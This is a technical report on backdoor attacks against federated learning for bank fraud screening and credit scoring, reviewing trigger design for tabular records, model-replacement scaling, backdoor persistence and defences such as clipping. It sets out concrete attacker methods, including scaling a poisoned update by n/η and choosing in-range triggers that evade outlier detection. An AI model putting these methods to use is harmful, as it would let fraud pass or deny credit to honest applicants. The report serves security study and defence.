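# Backdoor attacks on federated learning for credit and fraud decisions

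## Federated learning in lending and fraud screening, and what a backdoor is

Federated learning lets several organisations train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own records to itself. A bank learns to recognise fraud mainly from frauds against its own customers, and it sees rare or new schemes late. A lender trying to predict default knows what applicants have told it but little about how they spend. Pooling records would help in both cases, but privacy law and competition between institutions make that difficult. In federated training, the organisations instead exchange numbers that they compute from their records.

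No participant can inspect another's records, so nobody can confirm directly that those numbers came from honest training. A dishonest participant can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the finished model give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern is present and behave normally otherwise.

This report uses two invented cases as running examples. In the first, ten banks train a shared model to classify transfers as fraudulent or legitimate. This is horizontal federated learning, because each bank holds the same kinds of data (amounts, times, payees, the age of the account) on different customers. In the second, a lender scores loan applicants with help from a payments firm. The lender has their application forms and repayment histories, and the payments firm has a record of what they buy. Because the two companies hold different data on the same customers, this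 is vertical federated learning.

### Ten banks and one fraud model

Horizontal training runs in rounds. A server, the coordinator, sends the current shared model G(t) to the banks. Each bank i goes on training that model on its own transactions for a few passes and arrives at a local model L_i. It sends back the difference L_i − G(t), which is its update. The coordinator then computes the next shared model:

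G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

Here n is the number of banks in the round and η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the shared model moves. With η = 1, the old model cancels out and the new one is the average of the n local models.

One parameter in the model might be the weight it gives to a payee the customer has never paid before, currently set at 0.50. Nine banks find that it should be a little higher and return 0.52, while the tenth returns 0.32. The nine changes add up to +0.18 and the tenth is −0.18, so one bank cancels the other nine and the parameter stays at 0.50. The formula can't distinguish whether the tenth bank has unusual customers or is lying.

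Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, noted that plain averaging was then the only rule that working federated systems used, because it takes little computation and is accurate when every participant is honest. A common variant gives more weight to participants with more data. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, point out that this gives a participant another way to gain influence, by lying about the size of its dataset.

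Banks are now close to using such models on live accounts. In Taiwan, Taipei Fubon Bank and seven other banks began a joint fraud project in 2024 on a platform run by Taiwan AI Labs, using more than 26 million transactions and over 50 fraud indicators. 聯合新聞網's *土地銀行與金融同業結盟人工智慧實驗室 推 AI 防詐模型聯合學習計畫*, which covers Land Bank's part in the project, identifies the method as federated learning. According to 巫 (2026), in *北富銀8銀行聯手AI阻詐 4家年內落地應用*, the banks have finished a second stage of validation, and four of them plan to start using the model before the end of 2026. By the banks' own figures, precision in identifying suspect accounts (the share of flagged accounts that were correctly flagged) doubled overall, with smaller gains of 67% at Taiwan Cooperative Bank and 39% at KGI, Chang Hwa and First Bank.

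Other projects are at an earlier stage. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran trials with 13 institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. The federated model was trained on ten million artificial transactions and was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. A phase with real transactions was to follow. Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud* describes Swift as the coordinator, managing a central server that combines the results of local training. J.P. Morgan reports a proof of concept in which federated training improved the detection of patterns, such as location-based fraud, that may appear only rarely in a single institution's data. *Let's focus* (Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Consilient trains a model on data from more than 20 banks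 to examine transactions from high-risk countries, but elsewhere uses Consilient as an example of vertical training.

A system called "federated" does not necessarily use the procedure above. The National Payments Corporation of India started a pilot of a "federated AI model" with four banks, but The New Indian Express' *NPCI Launches Pilot AI Model to Detect Fraud* (2025) describes banks sharing insights from their own systems so that the corporation can compare risk scores. That may not involve averaging models, in which case an attack on averaging would not work.

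### A lender and a payments firm

In the vertical case, the lender is the active party, which holds the labels (who repaid and who defaulted) and makes the decision. The payments firm is a passive party, which supplies data but holds no labels. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for neural networks. The parties first agree on terms and model designs. Then they find their shared customers, typically with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties match their lists without revealing the customers they don't share.

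One training step, for one past customer, goes as follows. The lender sends the customer's identifier to the payments firm. The firm feeds its spending data x_P into its own part of the model, the bottom model f_P, and obtains a list of numbers called an embedding:

e_P = f_P(x_P)

It sends this embedding to the lender. The lender runs its own bottom model on the application data to get e_L, joins the two lists end to end, and passes them through the top model T, which turns them into a predicted probability of default:

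ŷ = T(e_L ⊕ e_P)

Now the lender compares ŷ with what the customer really did, y, and computes a loss ℓ(ŷ, y) that is large when the prediction was bad. It adjusts its own models to lower the loss. It also works out ∂ℓ/∂e_P, the gradient: for each number in the firm's embedding, how much the loss would change if that number rose slightly. This gradient goes back to the payments firm, which uses the chain rule to find the change its own parameters θ_P need:

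∂ℓ/∂θ_P = (∂ℓ/∂e_P) · (∂e_P/∂θ_P)

The firm takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the lender picks the next customer. The firm has never seen a label or the application form, and the lender has never seen a purchase. (The gradient does depend on the label, and several attacks try to read the label out of it.)

After training, each of the ten banks has a complete fraud model that it can run alone. The lender still depends on the payments firm, because the top model requires an embedding from the firm for every new applicant. The firm therefore takes part in every lending decision for as long as the system is in use.

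Federated learning may help lenders predict defaults more accurately. *Bank Credit Default Risk Assessment Model Based on Federated Learning* reports an AUC of 0.804 for a vertical model, 0.063 above the model trained on local data. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid; random guessing gives 0.5.) Business use in lending is less documented than in fraud screening, and the examples are older. *Use of telecommunications data for digital financial inclusion*, published by the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, describes how the Chinese online bank WeBank built credit-risk models for small businesses from invoice data that stayed in separate invoice centres. Arazzi and colleagues classify banks joining their data with invoice agencies as vertical, but several centres that each hold different businesses'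 invoices could also train horizontally. Zheng, Erihe and colleagues at Everbright Technology, a Chinese company, adapted the traditional credit scorecard, which is based on logistic regression, for vertical federated learning in *A Vertical Federated Learning Method for Interpretable Scorecard* (2020).

The credit model with the AUC of 0.804 includes XGBoost, a method built on decision trees, and Everbright's model is a scorecard. Recent research on vertical training has concentrated on neural networks, so an attack success rate measured on a neural top model may not carry over to a scorecard.

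### What a backdoor does, and how researchers measure it

Suppose the tenth bank, or someone inside it, wants certain transfers to pass as legitimate. The pattern that marks those transfers is the trigger, and "legitimate" is the target label. In the lending case, the target label is "approve", and the trigger can be a pattern in the embedding that the payments firm sends, so it doesn't have to appear in any customer's record.

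Nguyen and colleagues write the attacker's aim as the sum of two losses, which the attacker wants to make small at the same time. With the model written out as f_θ, it reads:

min over θ of Σ_{i in D} ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i) + Σ_{i in D_p} ℓ(f_θ(φ(x_i)), τ(y_i))

The first sum is over ordinary cases D and is smaller when the model's answers are more accurate. The second is over poisoned cases D_p, where the function φ adds the trigger to a record and τ replaces the true label with the target label. An honest participant minimises only the first sum, while the attacker minimises both, so testing the model on ordinary transfers gives little reason for suspicion.

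The two sums correspond to the two figures that nearly every study reports. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on cases without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of test cases from other classes that receive the target label once the trigger is added. If a tester adds the trigger to 1,000 fraudulent transfers and the model passes 930 of them as legitimate, the attack success rate is 93%. The count excludes legitimate transfers because the model would have passed most of them without the trigger.

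Both figures can mislead in finance. A fraud model with no backdoor might miss 200 of those 1,000 frauds, so a success rate of 20% would be no evidence of an attack. Where one transfer in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that never flags anything has a clean accuracy of 99.9%. Readers can therefore learn little from steady clean accuracy unless the study also gives the share of frauds that the model still catches.

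Attacks also differ in whether they change the training labels. The simplest method is to put the trigger on fraudulent transfers and relabel them as legitimate. A clean-label attack alters the data but leaves every label unchanged. The tenth bank can use either method, because it trains on its own premises and nobody audits its labels. Nguyen and colleagues count this freedom among the reasons federated systems are hard to defend. The payments firm has no labels to change, so it can only use a clean-label attack.

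### Two attacks that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial input is a record that someone alters at decision time to make an untampered model get it wrong. For example, a fraudster might split one large transfer into several odd amounts after learning by trial and error that the model doesn't flag them. This exploits an accidental weakness from training. A backdoor requires access to training, and the attacker chooses the trigger pattern in advance. In principle, retraining from scratch without the attacker distinguishes the two. The trigger should lose its special effect, but an adversarial input may well keep working because untampered models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses.

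Backdoors are harder to distinguish from adversarial inputs in the vertical case. The payments firm supplies part of the top model's input for every applicant, so it could send a distorted embedding even if it had behaved honestly throughout training, and that would be an adversarial input. A backdoor makes the attack more reliable because the top model has learned to respond to one particular pattern.

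Untargeted poisoning interferes with training to make the model worse at everything. Shejwalkar and colleagues, who studied this kind of attack, class it as an attack on availability, meaning that the service stops being useful to its legitimate users. The drop in accuracy that the attacker wants can also alert the victims. Shejwalkar and colleagues also divide backdoors into artificial ones, where someone must add the pattern to the input, and semantic ones, which respond to a property that some inputs already have. In banking, if the trigger for a semantic backdoor is a combination of features that real customers sometimes show, the hidden rule will also apply to people who know nothing about it.

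### Who could attack, and from what position

In the horizontal case, the attacker is one of the ten banks, a dishonest employee, or an intruder in one bank's systems. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only replace local data, those who can also manipulate the parameters of local training, and those who control the whole local training process. A fraud analyst who can edit case records would be the weakest kind, and an engineer who runs the training would be one of the stronger two. The bank can influence the shared model only through its update, and averaging with nine others dilutes that influence.

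The attacker's bank receives the full shared model each round, so someone with access to it can test whether the backdoor works. The attacker cannot see the other banks' transactions or individual updates. Most research also assumes that the coordinator is honest. To use the backdoor at decision time, the attacker needs a transaction that carries the trigger. An insider gains more by fooling the model at the other nine banks than at their own, but this requires someone to send a suitable transfer through one of those banks.

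Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that manipulated updates are unlikely to be a major risk in small federations such as those between banks, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. They also found that poisoned data had no effect in federations of this kind, even under plain averaging. However, that finding concerns untargeted poisoning and does not cover attacks that leave general accuracy intact. The argument from contracts is stronger, because a named bank has a great deal to lose if the coordinator can trace its updates. It applies less well to an employee, who already has access and may not expect anyone to trace the update to a person. In their experiments on large federations of devices, Shejwalkar and colleagues treat hostile control of 1% of participants as impractically high, but one hostile bank in a federation of ten is already 10%.

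During training, the payments firm can send any embedding it likes and alter the gradients it receives before it updates its bottom model. At decision time, it can add the trigger for any applicant it chooses, without an accomplice or a change to the application form. It cannot see the labels, the top model or the lender's own embeddings. The lender sees every embedding and can compare them, but it cannot simply drop a firm it suspects because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, removing a party usually means rebuilding the system.

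Researchers disagree about how much the firm knows about the task. Published vertical attacks assume some inside knowledge, often the label of at least one customer. Zhao and colleagues object that an active party has no duty to disclose the task, let alone the meaning of its classes. They propose a stricter standard in which the attacker starts with no task-related knowledge, and conclude that no existing attack remains feasible under it. That standard looks somewhat too strict for a payments firm. A company that supplies data to a lender can guess that the model predicts whether people repay, and it may learn from its own records that a particular customer got a loan. However, it still does not know which of its thousands of customers the lender has marked as defaulters.

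## What a trigger looks like in loan and transaction records

Most research on backdoors has used images, where the trigger is typically a small patch, such as a white square in one corner. Every pixel in a greyscale image takes a value between 0 and 255, so an attacker can put the same patch on any image and the file will still be valid. In a loan record, however, each column has its own kind of value and its own limits. *Tabdoor* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 40,000, which is a reasonable income but makes no sense as an age.

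Categories limit the attacker further. One-hot encoding, a common way to turn a category into numbers, gives each option its own column, such as "rents", "owns outright" and "has a mortgage". Exactly one of these columns should contain a 1. A trigger that puts a 1 in two of them creates an impossible record, which a simple validity check will find. A table's columns also have no meaningful order, so a table has no equivalent of the corner of an image.

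A single column in a loan record can affect a prediction much more than a single pixel in an image can. Pleiter and colleagues found that, in a loan model with no backdoor, setting the loan's sub-grade to one particular value sent more than 90% of predictions to the same class. An attacker who uses such a column as the trigger may get most of the effect without planting a backdoor, so comparing the results with those of an untampered model is even more important here than it is for images.

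Someone must also be able to put the trigger into a real record at decision time. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, a study of insurance models, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) note that an applicant can adjust their stated weight a little, but that a false age would invalidate the contract. Similarly, loan applicants choose the purpose and the amount, but the lender may check their income against payslips, and it sets the interest rate itself. In the fraud case, an accomplice can choose the amount and time of a transfer but not the age of the account.

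The payments firm has more freedom, since it supplies its own columns for every applicant. *Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) points out that a passive party's trigger doesn't have to look natural, because the other parties never see the data.

### A trigger as a hidden rule

Suppose the tenth bank wants certain fraudulent transfers to pass, and picks three ordinary values as its trigger: an amount between 700 and 800, a time between 14:00 and 15:00, and the reference "rent". Its training data might then include these records:

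| Amount | Time | Reference | True class | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 14:20 | Rent | Fraud | Legitimate |
| 720 | 14:45 | Rent | Fraud | Legitimate |
| 760 | 14:10 | Gift | Fraud | Fraud |
| 750 | 03:30 | Rent | Fraud | Fraud |

The last two records have two of the three values and keep their true label. A model that fits all four has in effect learned a rule:

IF amount is 700–800 AND time is 14:00–15:00 AND reference is "rent", THEN legitimate; OTHERWISE judge as usual.

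A neural network stores this rule across many parameters rather than as an explicit statement, so inspecting the parameters doesn't reveal it.

The rule will sometimes apply by accident. If 5% of transfers fall in that range of amounts, 10% in that hour and 4% have that reference, and the three are unrelated, then one transfer in 5,000 matches all three (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.0002). That is 200 accidental matches in a million transfers. A rarer combination produces fewer of these, but it is also easier to notice.

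A decision tree can represent such a rule exactly, with one split for each condition, and a neural network can approximate it. A traditional scorecard adds points for each value separately, so it can't give extra points only to transfers that meet all three conditions. It would have to give them to every rent payment and every transfer in that hour, which would change many ordinary decisions.

The rule can also work against customers. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a malicious bank that picks a particular number of mortgage accounts as its trigger and labels records with that number "Charged Off", meaning the lender has written off the loan. Rival banks that use the shared model then reject good applicants, who may go to the attacker instead. Unlike most triggers, this one needs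 no accomplice, because some applicants already have that number of mortgages.

### Impossible values and ordinary values

Pleiter and colleagues compared two ways of choosing trigger values. The first uses values that never occur in the data, set above a column's maximum by a tenth of its range. They adapted it from an earlier federated attack on loan data that split the trigger among several participants. The second uses the most frequent value in each of three columns and relies on the combination being rare. No record in their datasets had all three values.

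One study tested two triggers on loan data from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lender. The first used impossible values, with a grade coded as 8, a sub-grade of 39 and an interest rate of 34.089%. The second used ordinary values, with a grade of 2, a sub-grade of 10 and a rate of 10.99%. The study tested both kinds of trigger on three neural networks designed for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer), using LendingClub, a dataset on forest types and a physics dataset. All training used pooled data, with no federation.

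Both triggers worked, and clean accuracy hardly changed. With an impossible value in one column, the attack success rate was close to 100% on every model and dataset once 3% of the training records carried the trigger, and most columns needed far fewer poisoned records. Ordinary values needed more, up to 100 times as many on the physics data. On the loan data, success with ordinary values also varied across five runs, from 84% to 100% for TabNet with 2% of records poisoned and from 66% to 100% for SAINT with 1%.

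These figures overstate what the backdoor achieved. The loan models were right only about 67% of the time on two equally common classes, so about a third of loans would be mislabeled without any trigger. On the physics data, the ordinary trigger values sent nearly 90% of test cases to the target class before any poisoning. The choice of columns is also a problem for the lending scenario, because LendingClub sets the grade, sub-grade and interest rate, so an applicant couldn't enter the trigger values. An insider could, but a range check would reject the impossible ones.

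Three of the same researchers later extended the attack to categories. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, replace each category with a number that depends on how common it is:

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the number of records in the category and c_max is the number in the most common one. If 50 applicants rent and 30 own their home, renting becomes 0 and owning becomes 20/49, or about 0.41. Once every column is numeric, the trigger can be a single shift δ that the attacker adds to the whole record:

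x̂ = clip(x + δ)

The clip function moves any value outside its column's range back to the nearest limit, and the attacker then converts the numbers back into real categories. The attacker uses a separate model to calculate a δ that makes shifted records resemble the target class while keeping them near each column's most common values. The result depends on the original record, so poisoned records don't have to share a fixed combination of values.

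Tajalli and colleagues tested this attack on five datasets, again with pooled training. With 1% of records poisoned, it succeeded more than 90% of the time in most combinations of model and dataset. They also re-ran the ordinary-value attack from *Tabdoor* and a simpler attack that uses random values from within each column's range. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates over four models (the three neural networks and XGBoost, a tree method) with 2% of records poisoned.

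| Dataset | Records | Most common values (Pleiter and colleagues) | Random values in range | Shifted records (Tajalli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 32,561 | 2–19% | 53–100% | 93–100% |
| Bank marketing | 11,162 | 24–99% | 73–100% | 88–100% |
| Credit card fraud | 284,807 | 97–100% | 99.9–100% | 95–100% |

The older attack failed on the census data, even though it had worked in almost all of its original tests. Random values did much better, so the requirement to stay within the normal range can't fully explain the failure. Very common values probably make poisoned records harder for a model to distinguish. Staying in range does help the attacker avoid simple checks. On the census data, Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, flagged 520 records, none of which were among the 520 that Tajalli and colleagues had poisoned.

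The credit card results are much better evidence that an attacker can get honest payments blocked than that one can get fraudulent payments approved. In that dataset 99.8% of transactions are legitimate, and the success formula that Tajalli and colleagues give doesn't exclude records that already belong to the target class. If the tests included those records, a model with no backdoor would score about 99.8% when the target is "legitimate". The reported 99.86% to 99.98%, at 1% poisoning, would then be almost no evidence that frauds get through. With "fraud" as the target, between 99.7% and 99.99% of triggered transactions received that label. A repair procedure cut success to 0.15% in one of the neural networks, so in that case the planted rule was responsible and the shift alone was not enough.

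The shift may also be hard to apply in practice because it can change any column, including race and family relationship in the census data. An outside applicant could rarely alter so many fields at once, but a partner who supplies the data could.

Another test is relevant to federated learning because each bank sees only its own customers. When the attacker could use only a tenth of the data to design the trigger, the attack's success rate stayed above 99% on credit card transactions but fell to between 52% and 83% on the small bank marketing dataset. The share of poisoned records is harder to apply to federated learning. If ten banks hold equal numbers of records, 2% of all records is 20% of the attacking bank's own, and the other banks' updates then dilute the attacking bank's update.

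### Two insurance models, two results

Kühlem and colleagues, several of whom work at the German insurer Debeka, attacked models for two insurance tasks. For each task they built a neural network and a gradient-boosted tree model (LightGBM). They added invented records with a chosen pattern and a false outcome, then measured how the predictions for similar records changed.

The first task was to predict the size of a person's health insurance claims, from 11,123 training records. One pattern consisted of a disease, a city and a job title. Adding a single record with this pattern and a falsely low claim cut the predicted claim for that record by about half. Adding very few such records also lowered predictions for other people with the pattern, and the models' overall error didn't noticeably change. Two other patterns worked about as well.

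The same approach mostly failed on the second task, detecting fraudulent vehicle claims. The training set had 12,335 records, and it usually took at least 200 identical copies of an invented record to make the model classify even that record as legitimate. The most successful pattern included a misspelled car make that occurred only three times in the data. With that pattern, the neural network classified the copied record as legitimate after 40 additions, but it took more than 200 for the network to reliably do the same with variations of the record. When the researchers varied the added records to make them less conspicuous, the tree model didn't learn any of the patterns, even after 1,000 additions.

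Kühlem and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The health data has fewer columns, and some influential ones contain rare categories that make good triggers. The fraud models were also tuned to catch as much fraud as possible. They caught 95.7% of frauds, but only about 12% of the claims they flagged were fraudulent, so an attacker had to overcome the models' strong tendency to flag claims.

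Model size also had some effect, more clearly in the tree models than in the neural networks. The neural network for health claims had 52,291 parameters and the one for fraud had 701, but shrinking the health network didn't protect it. The original tree model for fraud required at least 170 records in every leaf (the end of a branch, where the tree outputs its prediction), which makes it hard to learn a rule that covers only a handful of cases. A more complex version, with a minimum of 20 records per leaf and several other settings changed, was much easier to attack.

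Of the three studies, only this one tried to make fraud look legitimate and measured the attack's success on cases the model would otherwise flag. It doesn't show that fraud models are safe in general, because it covers one fraud dataset and one family of simple attacks. Still, its results show that near-perfect attack success on a benchmark doesn't replace a test on the lender's own model. Ordinary data preparation may also stop a simple attack, because removing duplicates would delete the identical copies and dropping an uninformative column could remove part of the pattern.

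### What the loan datasets record

Much of the research on federated backdoors in finance uses a benchmark called LOAN, which also comes from LendingClub. Zhou and colleagues describe a version with 2,260,668 records and 91 columns, one for the label and 90 for the model's input. They divide the records among 51 participants by the borrower's state, to imitate a group of regional banks.

The label is the loan's status, which has nine possible values: current, fully paid, in a grace period, 16–30 days late, 31–120 days late, in default, charged off, and two more for loans that did not meet the credit policy and were either fully paid or charged off. All nine describe loans the lender has already made, so the benchmark has no label for "approve" or "refuse" and no outcomes for applicants the lender turned away.

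The input columns include the latest payment information, which a lender doesn't have when deciding on an application. A model trained with those columns is closer to a tool for monitoring existing loans than one for deciding on applications. It might also rely so heavily on recent payments that a trigger in the application data would have a different effect without them.

The nine classes also affect what counts as a successful attack. If a trigger changes a prediction from "current" to "fully paid", the attack has succeeded by the usual definition, but no lender would have refused a borrower with either status. A result on LOAN therefore shows that a federated model of loan records can learn a hidden rule. To show that the attack could affect credit approval, a researcher would have to remove everything recorded after the lending decision, group the statuses into good and bad outcomes,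 and test whether the trigger moves applicants across the lender's cut-off.

Pleiter and colleagues did part of this. They removed columns that investors couldn't see before a loan was issued, dropped loans that were still running, and sorted the rest into good and bad investments. Good loans made up 78.5%, so they removed loans at random to balance the two classes, which left 588,892. The 67% accuracy reflects how much harder the task is without later information. But they used only loans that LendingClub had accepted, so the task resembles an investor's choice among approved loans. They also call this dataset LOAN, so a success rate reported for LOAN may come from either the nine-class or the two-class task.

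Chen and colleagues test a universal trigger in vertical training on two public credit datasets, LendingClub and Zhongyuan. Their task has two classes of unequal size, and in their scenario a lending platform tries to get loans approved for applicants with poor credit. This is closer than LOAN to the case of the lender and the payments firm, although the model's output is still a prediction about credit, and the decision to lend comes later.

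### Gradient-boosted trees

Many lenders and fraud teams prefer gradient-boosted trees to neural networks because the trees are accurate on tabular data and handle missing values and a mix of numeric and categorical columns well. The method builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used implementations.

When one organisation holds all the data, these models are clearly vulnerable, with the vehicle fraud model as the main exception. Pleiter and colleagues reached 100% success on XGBoost with few poisoned records in most of their tests, including all those on loans. Tajalli and colleagues needed gradients to calculate their shift, which trees don't provide, so they designed it on a neural network and used it to poison the data for XGBoost. With 1% of records poisoned, it worked at least 93% of the time on every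 dataset. They also submitted poisoned data to Google's Vertex AI, a commercial service that chooses and trains a model automatically. The attack succeeded at least 97% of the time on all five datasets, and the service gave no warning.

There is very little evidence on federated trees. All three studies trained on pooled data, and Tajalli and colleagues list federated training as future work. Zhou and colleagues trained federated models on LOAN, but used logistic regression rather than trees. Chen and colleagues attacked a vertical system of joined models trained with gradients.

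Results for trees trained on pooled data may not hold for federated trees, which are trained differently. A coordinator can average two neural networks number by number because each position has the same role in both, but it can't average two trees this way if one splits first on the amount and the other on the payee. Federated systems for trees either combine statistics from the participants to choose each split or collect whole trees that participants have grown separately. A dishonest bank could falsify its statistics in the first design or contribute a poisoned tree in the second, and the tests on pooled data don't measure how well either attack would work.

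## How one bank's poisoned update changes the shared model

The tests on pooled data added poisoned records directly to one training set. In a federation, the attacker has to train a local model that contains the backdoor, and enough of the backdoor has to survive averaging to work in the shared model.

### Training the poisoned model

The tenth bank trains the shared model G(t) on batches that mix ordinary, correctly labelled records with poisoned records, which carry the trigger and the target label. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses 10 poisoned records in every batch of 64 for the LOAN data. The ordinary records keep the model accurate on cases without the trigger.

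In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) also had the attacker train with smaller steps than the honest participants, so that the finished model stayed close to the one the coordinator had sent out. This finished model, X, responds to the trigger as the attacker wants, but so far it exists only at the tenth bank.

### Dilution and replacement

If the bank sends its update X − G(t) as it is, the averaging rule gives:

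G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n)(X − G(t)) + (η/n) Σ_honest (L_i − G(t))

The middle term is all the attacker contributes. It moves the shared model a fraction η/n of the way towards X. With ten banks, the model moves a tenth of the way if η = 1 and a hundredth if η = 0.1. A parameter with the value 0.50 in the shared model and 0.80 in X would rise by 0.03 in the first case and 0.003 in the second. A backdoor depends on many parameters changing together, so a model that has moved a tenth of the way to X may not respond to the trigger.

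The bank can repeat the attack in later rounds. If the honest updates cancelled out and X stayed the same, the shared model would be about halfway to X after 7 rounds with η = 1, and after 69 rounds with η = 0.1. In practice, the honest banks' updates may pull the model back.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a way to skip the wait, which they call model replacement. They set G(t+1) equal to X and solved for the model L̃ that the attacker would have to submit:

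L̃ − G(t) = (n/η)(X − G(t)) − Σ_honest (L_i − G(t))

The attacker can't see the honest updates in the last term, but once the shared model has nearly finished training, those updates mostly cancel each other out, so the attacker can omit the term. This leaves the ordinary poisoned update multiplied by a factor γ = n/η. The coordinator then multiplies it by η/n, which cancels γ, so the next shared model is X plus one ordinary step from the honest banks.

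In the single-update experiments by Xie and colleagues, ten participants took part in each round and η was 0.1, so they scaled the attacker's update by γ = 10/0.1 = 100. (Their paper prints the ratio upside down, as η/N, which would shrink the update.) In the example above, the bank would report a change of +30 instead of +0.30. The coordinator would multiply this by 0.01, bringing the parameter to 0.80. If honest banks report changes of about 0.02, the attacker's change is 1,500 times as large. The coordinator could easily notice that, unless the federation uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

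Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used a factor of 100, but their n was the whole federation of 100 participants, including those who sit out a round, and their η was 1 for images. The attacker doesn't need the exact factor. In their word-prediction tests, the attack still had a high success rate with smaller factors, and larger factors didn't ruin the model's ordinary accuracy.

If the coordinator gives more weight to banks with more data, the factor is the total number of records in the round divided by the product of η and the attacker's own number of records (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*). With η = 1, a bank that holds 40% of the records needs a factor of 2.5, compared with 10 under equal weights.

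An attacker must control the update itself to scale it. A fraud analyst who can only edit case records can't scale it, and would have to rely on many unscaled updates.

### One large update or many ordinary ones

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared scaled and unscaled updates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each round used ten participants chosen at random from 100, and the attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature, such as racing stripes, as birds. One scaled update immediately raised the attack's success rate to almost 100% and left ordinary accuracy unchanged, whereas one unscaled update failed. When attackers could take part repeatedly, controlling 1% of participants with scaling worked as well as controlling 20% without it. The success rates were measured on rotated and cropped copies of three held-out images per feature, so they are weak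 evidence of how well the backdoor would work on new cars.

Xie and colleagues found that scaled updates also worked on LOAN and three image datasets. The backdoor's success rate was high right after the attack, then declined as honest training continued. On handwritten digits, the success rate of a backdoor that one attacker planted with the full trigger fell to 21% after 50 rounds.

Repeated unscaled updates take longer to work, but the attacker can renew the backdoor in every round. A high success rate while the attacker is still doing so doesn't show that the backdoor would last. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, argue that researchers should measure persistence only from the last malicious update. They found that 12 of 19 studies reported no results for a period of training with only honest updates. In their own image experiments with scaled updates, a single attacker who struck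 four times came within 6.1 percentage points of four attackers. One bank with regular access may therefore gain little from recruiting accomplices.

### Why honest training weakens a backdoor

After the attack stops, the honest banks continue training a model that contains the hidden rule. Few of their records carry the trigger, so their training does little to preserve the rule. Some of the parameters that store the rule also affect ordinary decisions, so the rule can degrade when the honest banks' training changes those parameters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

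A backdoor tends to last longer if the attacker plants it late in training. Early on, all participants are learning the same patterns, so their combined update is large and quickly overwrites a backdoor. Later, their updates reflect the peculiarities of their own data and mostly cancel out. In the word-prediction tests, backdoors planted after 90% of the training tended to last a long time.

The coordinator's learning rate, η, also affects how quickly a backdoor takes hold and how long it lasts. In *BackFed*, a benchmark that tests attacks and defences under the same conditions, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a higher η let an unscaled attack take hold faster but also made the model forget it faster. With η = 0.1, the attack was slower and the backdoor lasted longer. They recommend a value between 0.4 and 0.6. The averaging rule suggests that a low rate is an especially poor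 choice against a scaled update. The attacker's factor n/η cancels the low rate, but at η = 0.1 the honest updates that might repair the damage are still applied at a tenth of their strength.

Honest banks can also correct the rule directly if they hold correctly labeled records that carry the trigger. In finance, this depends on which label the backdoor makes the model assign. In the earlier example of rent payments in the early afternoon, about 200 transfers in a million matched the trigger by accident. Nearly all of those would be legitimate, so they would agree with the planted rule. If one transfer in a thousand is fraudulent and fraud is unrelated to the trigger, only one transfer in five million is a fraud that contradicts the rule.

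A backdoor that rejects borrowers with a certain number of mortgages should fade faster, because the other banks probably have many such borrowers who repaid. None of these studies compared the two cases, however.

### The early dispute

Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that federated learning is vulnerable to backdoors in general, because a federation with millions of participants can't exclude every dishonest one. Sun and colleagues at Google replied in 2019 with tests on digits written by 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain writers' 7s as 1s. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest participants could hold correctly labelled examples of those 7s.

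In these experiments, the attack's success depended largely on the share of participants who were attackers. It worked when attackers made up 3.3% of participants, enough to put one in every round. It became weaker below 1%, and at 0.33% an attacker appeared only once every ten rounds. The attack was also harder when it had to cover more writers, because the model then had more exceptions to learn.

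Sun and colleagues also tested clipping, in which the coordinator shrinks any update above a fixed size. About 90% of honest updates were smaller than 2 in most rounds. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own but helped when the coordinator also added a small amount of random noise.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tried clipping with noise on a word prediction task with 1,000 participants per round. The attack still worked for some of their target sentences when at least 5% of participants were malicious, and settings strict enough to stop it also made ordinary predictions much worse. Both teams found that clipping weakens the attack, but they disagreed about how much it worsens ordinary predictions. They had measured this on different tasks and with different shares of attackers.

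### BackFed's results under common conditions

By 2025, researchers had published many more attacks, but their results were hard to compare. Dao and colleagues found that studies differed in the number of attackers, how often attackers took part, and learning rates. Some of the code contained errors. Most attacks added the trigger after the software had rescaled the image, but a real attacker would have to put it in the original. One attack used values that no valid image could contain, and it became much less effective when Dao and colleagues corrected the values.

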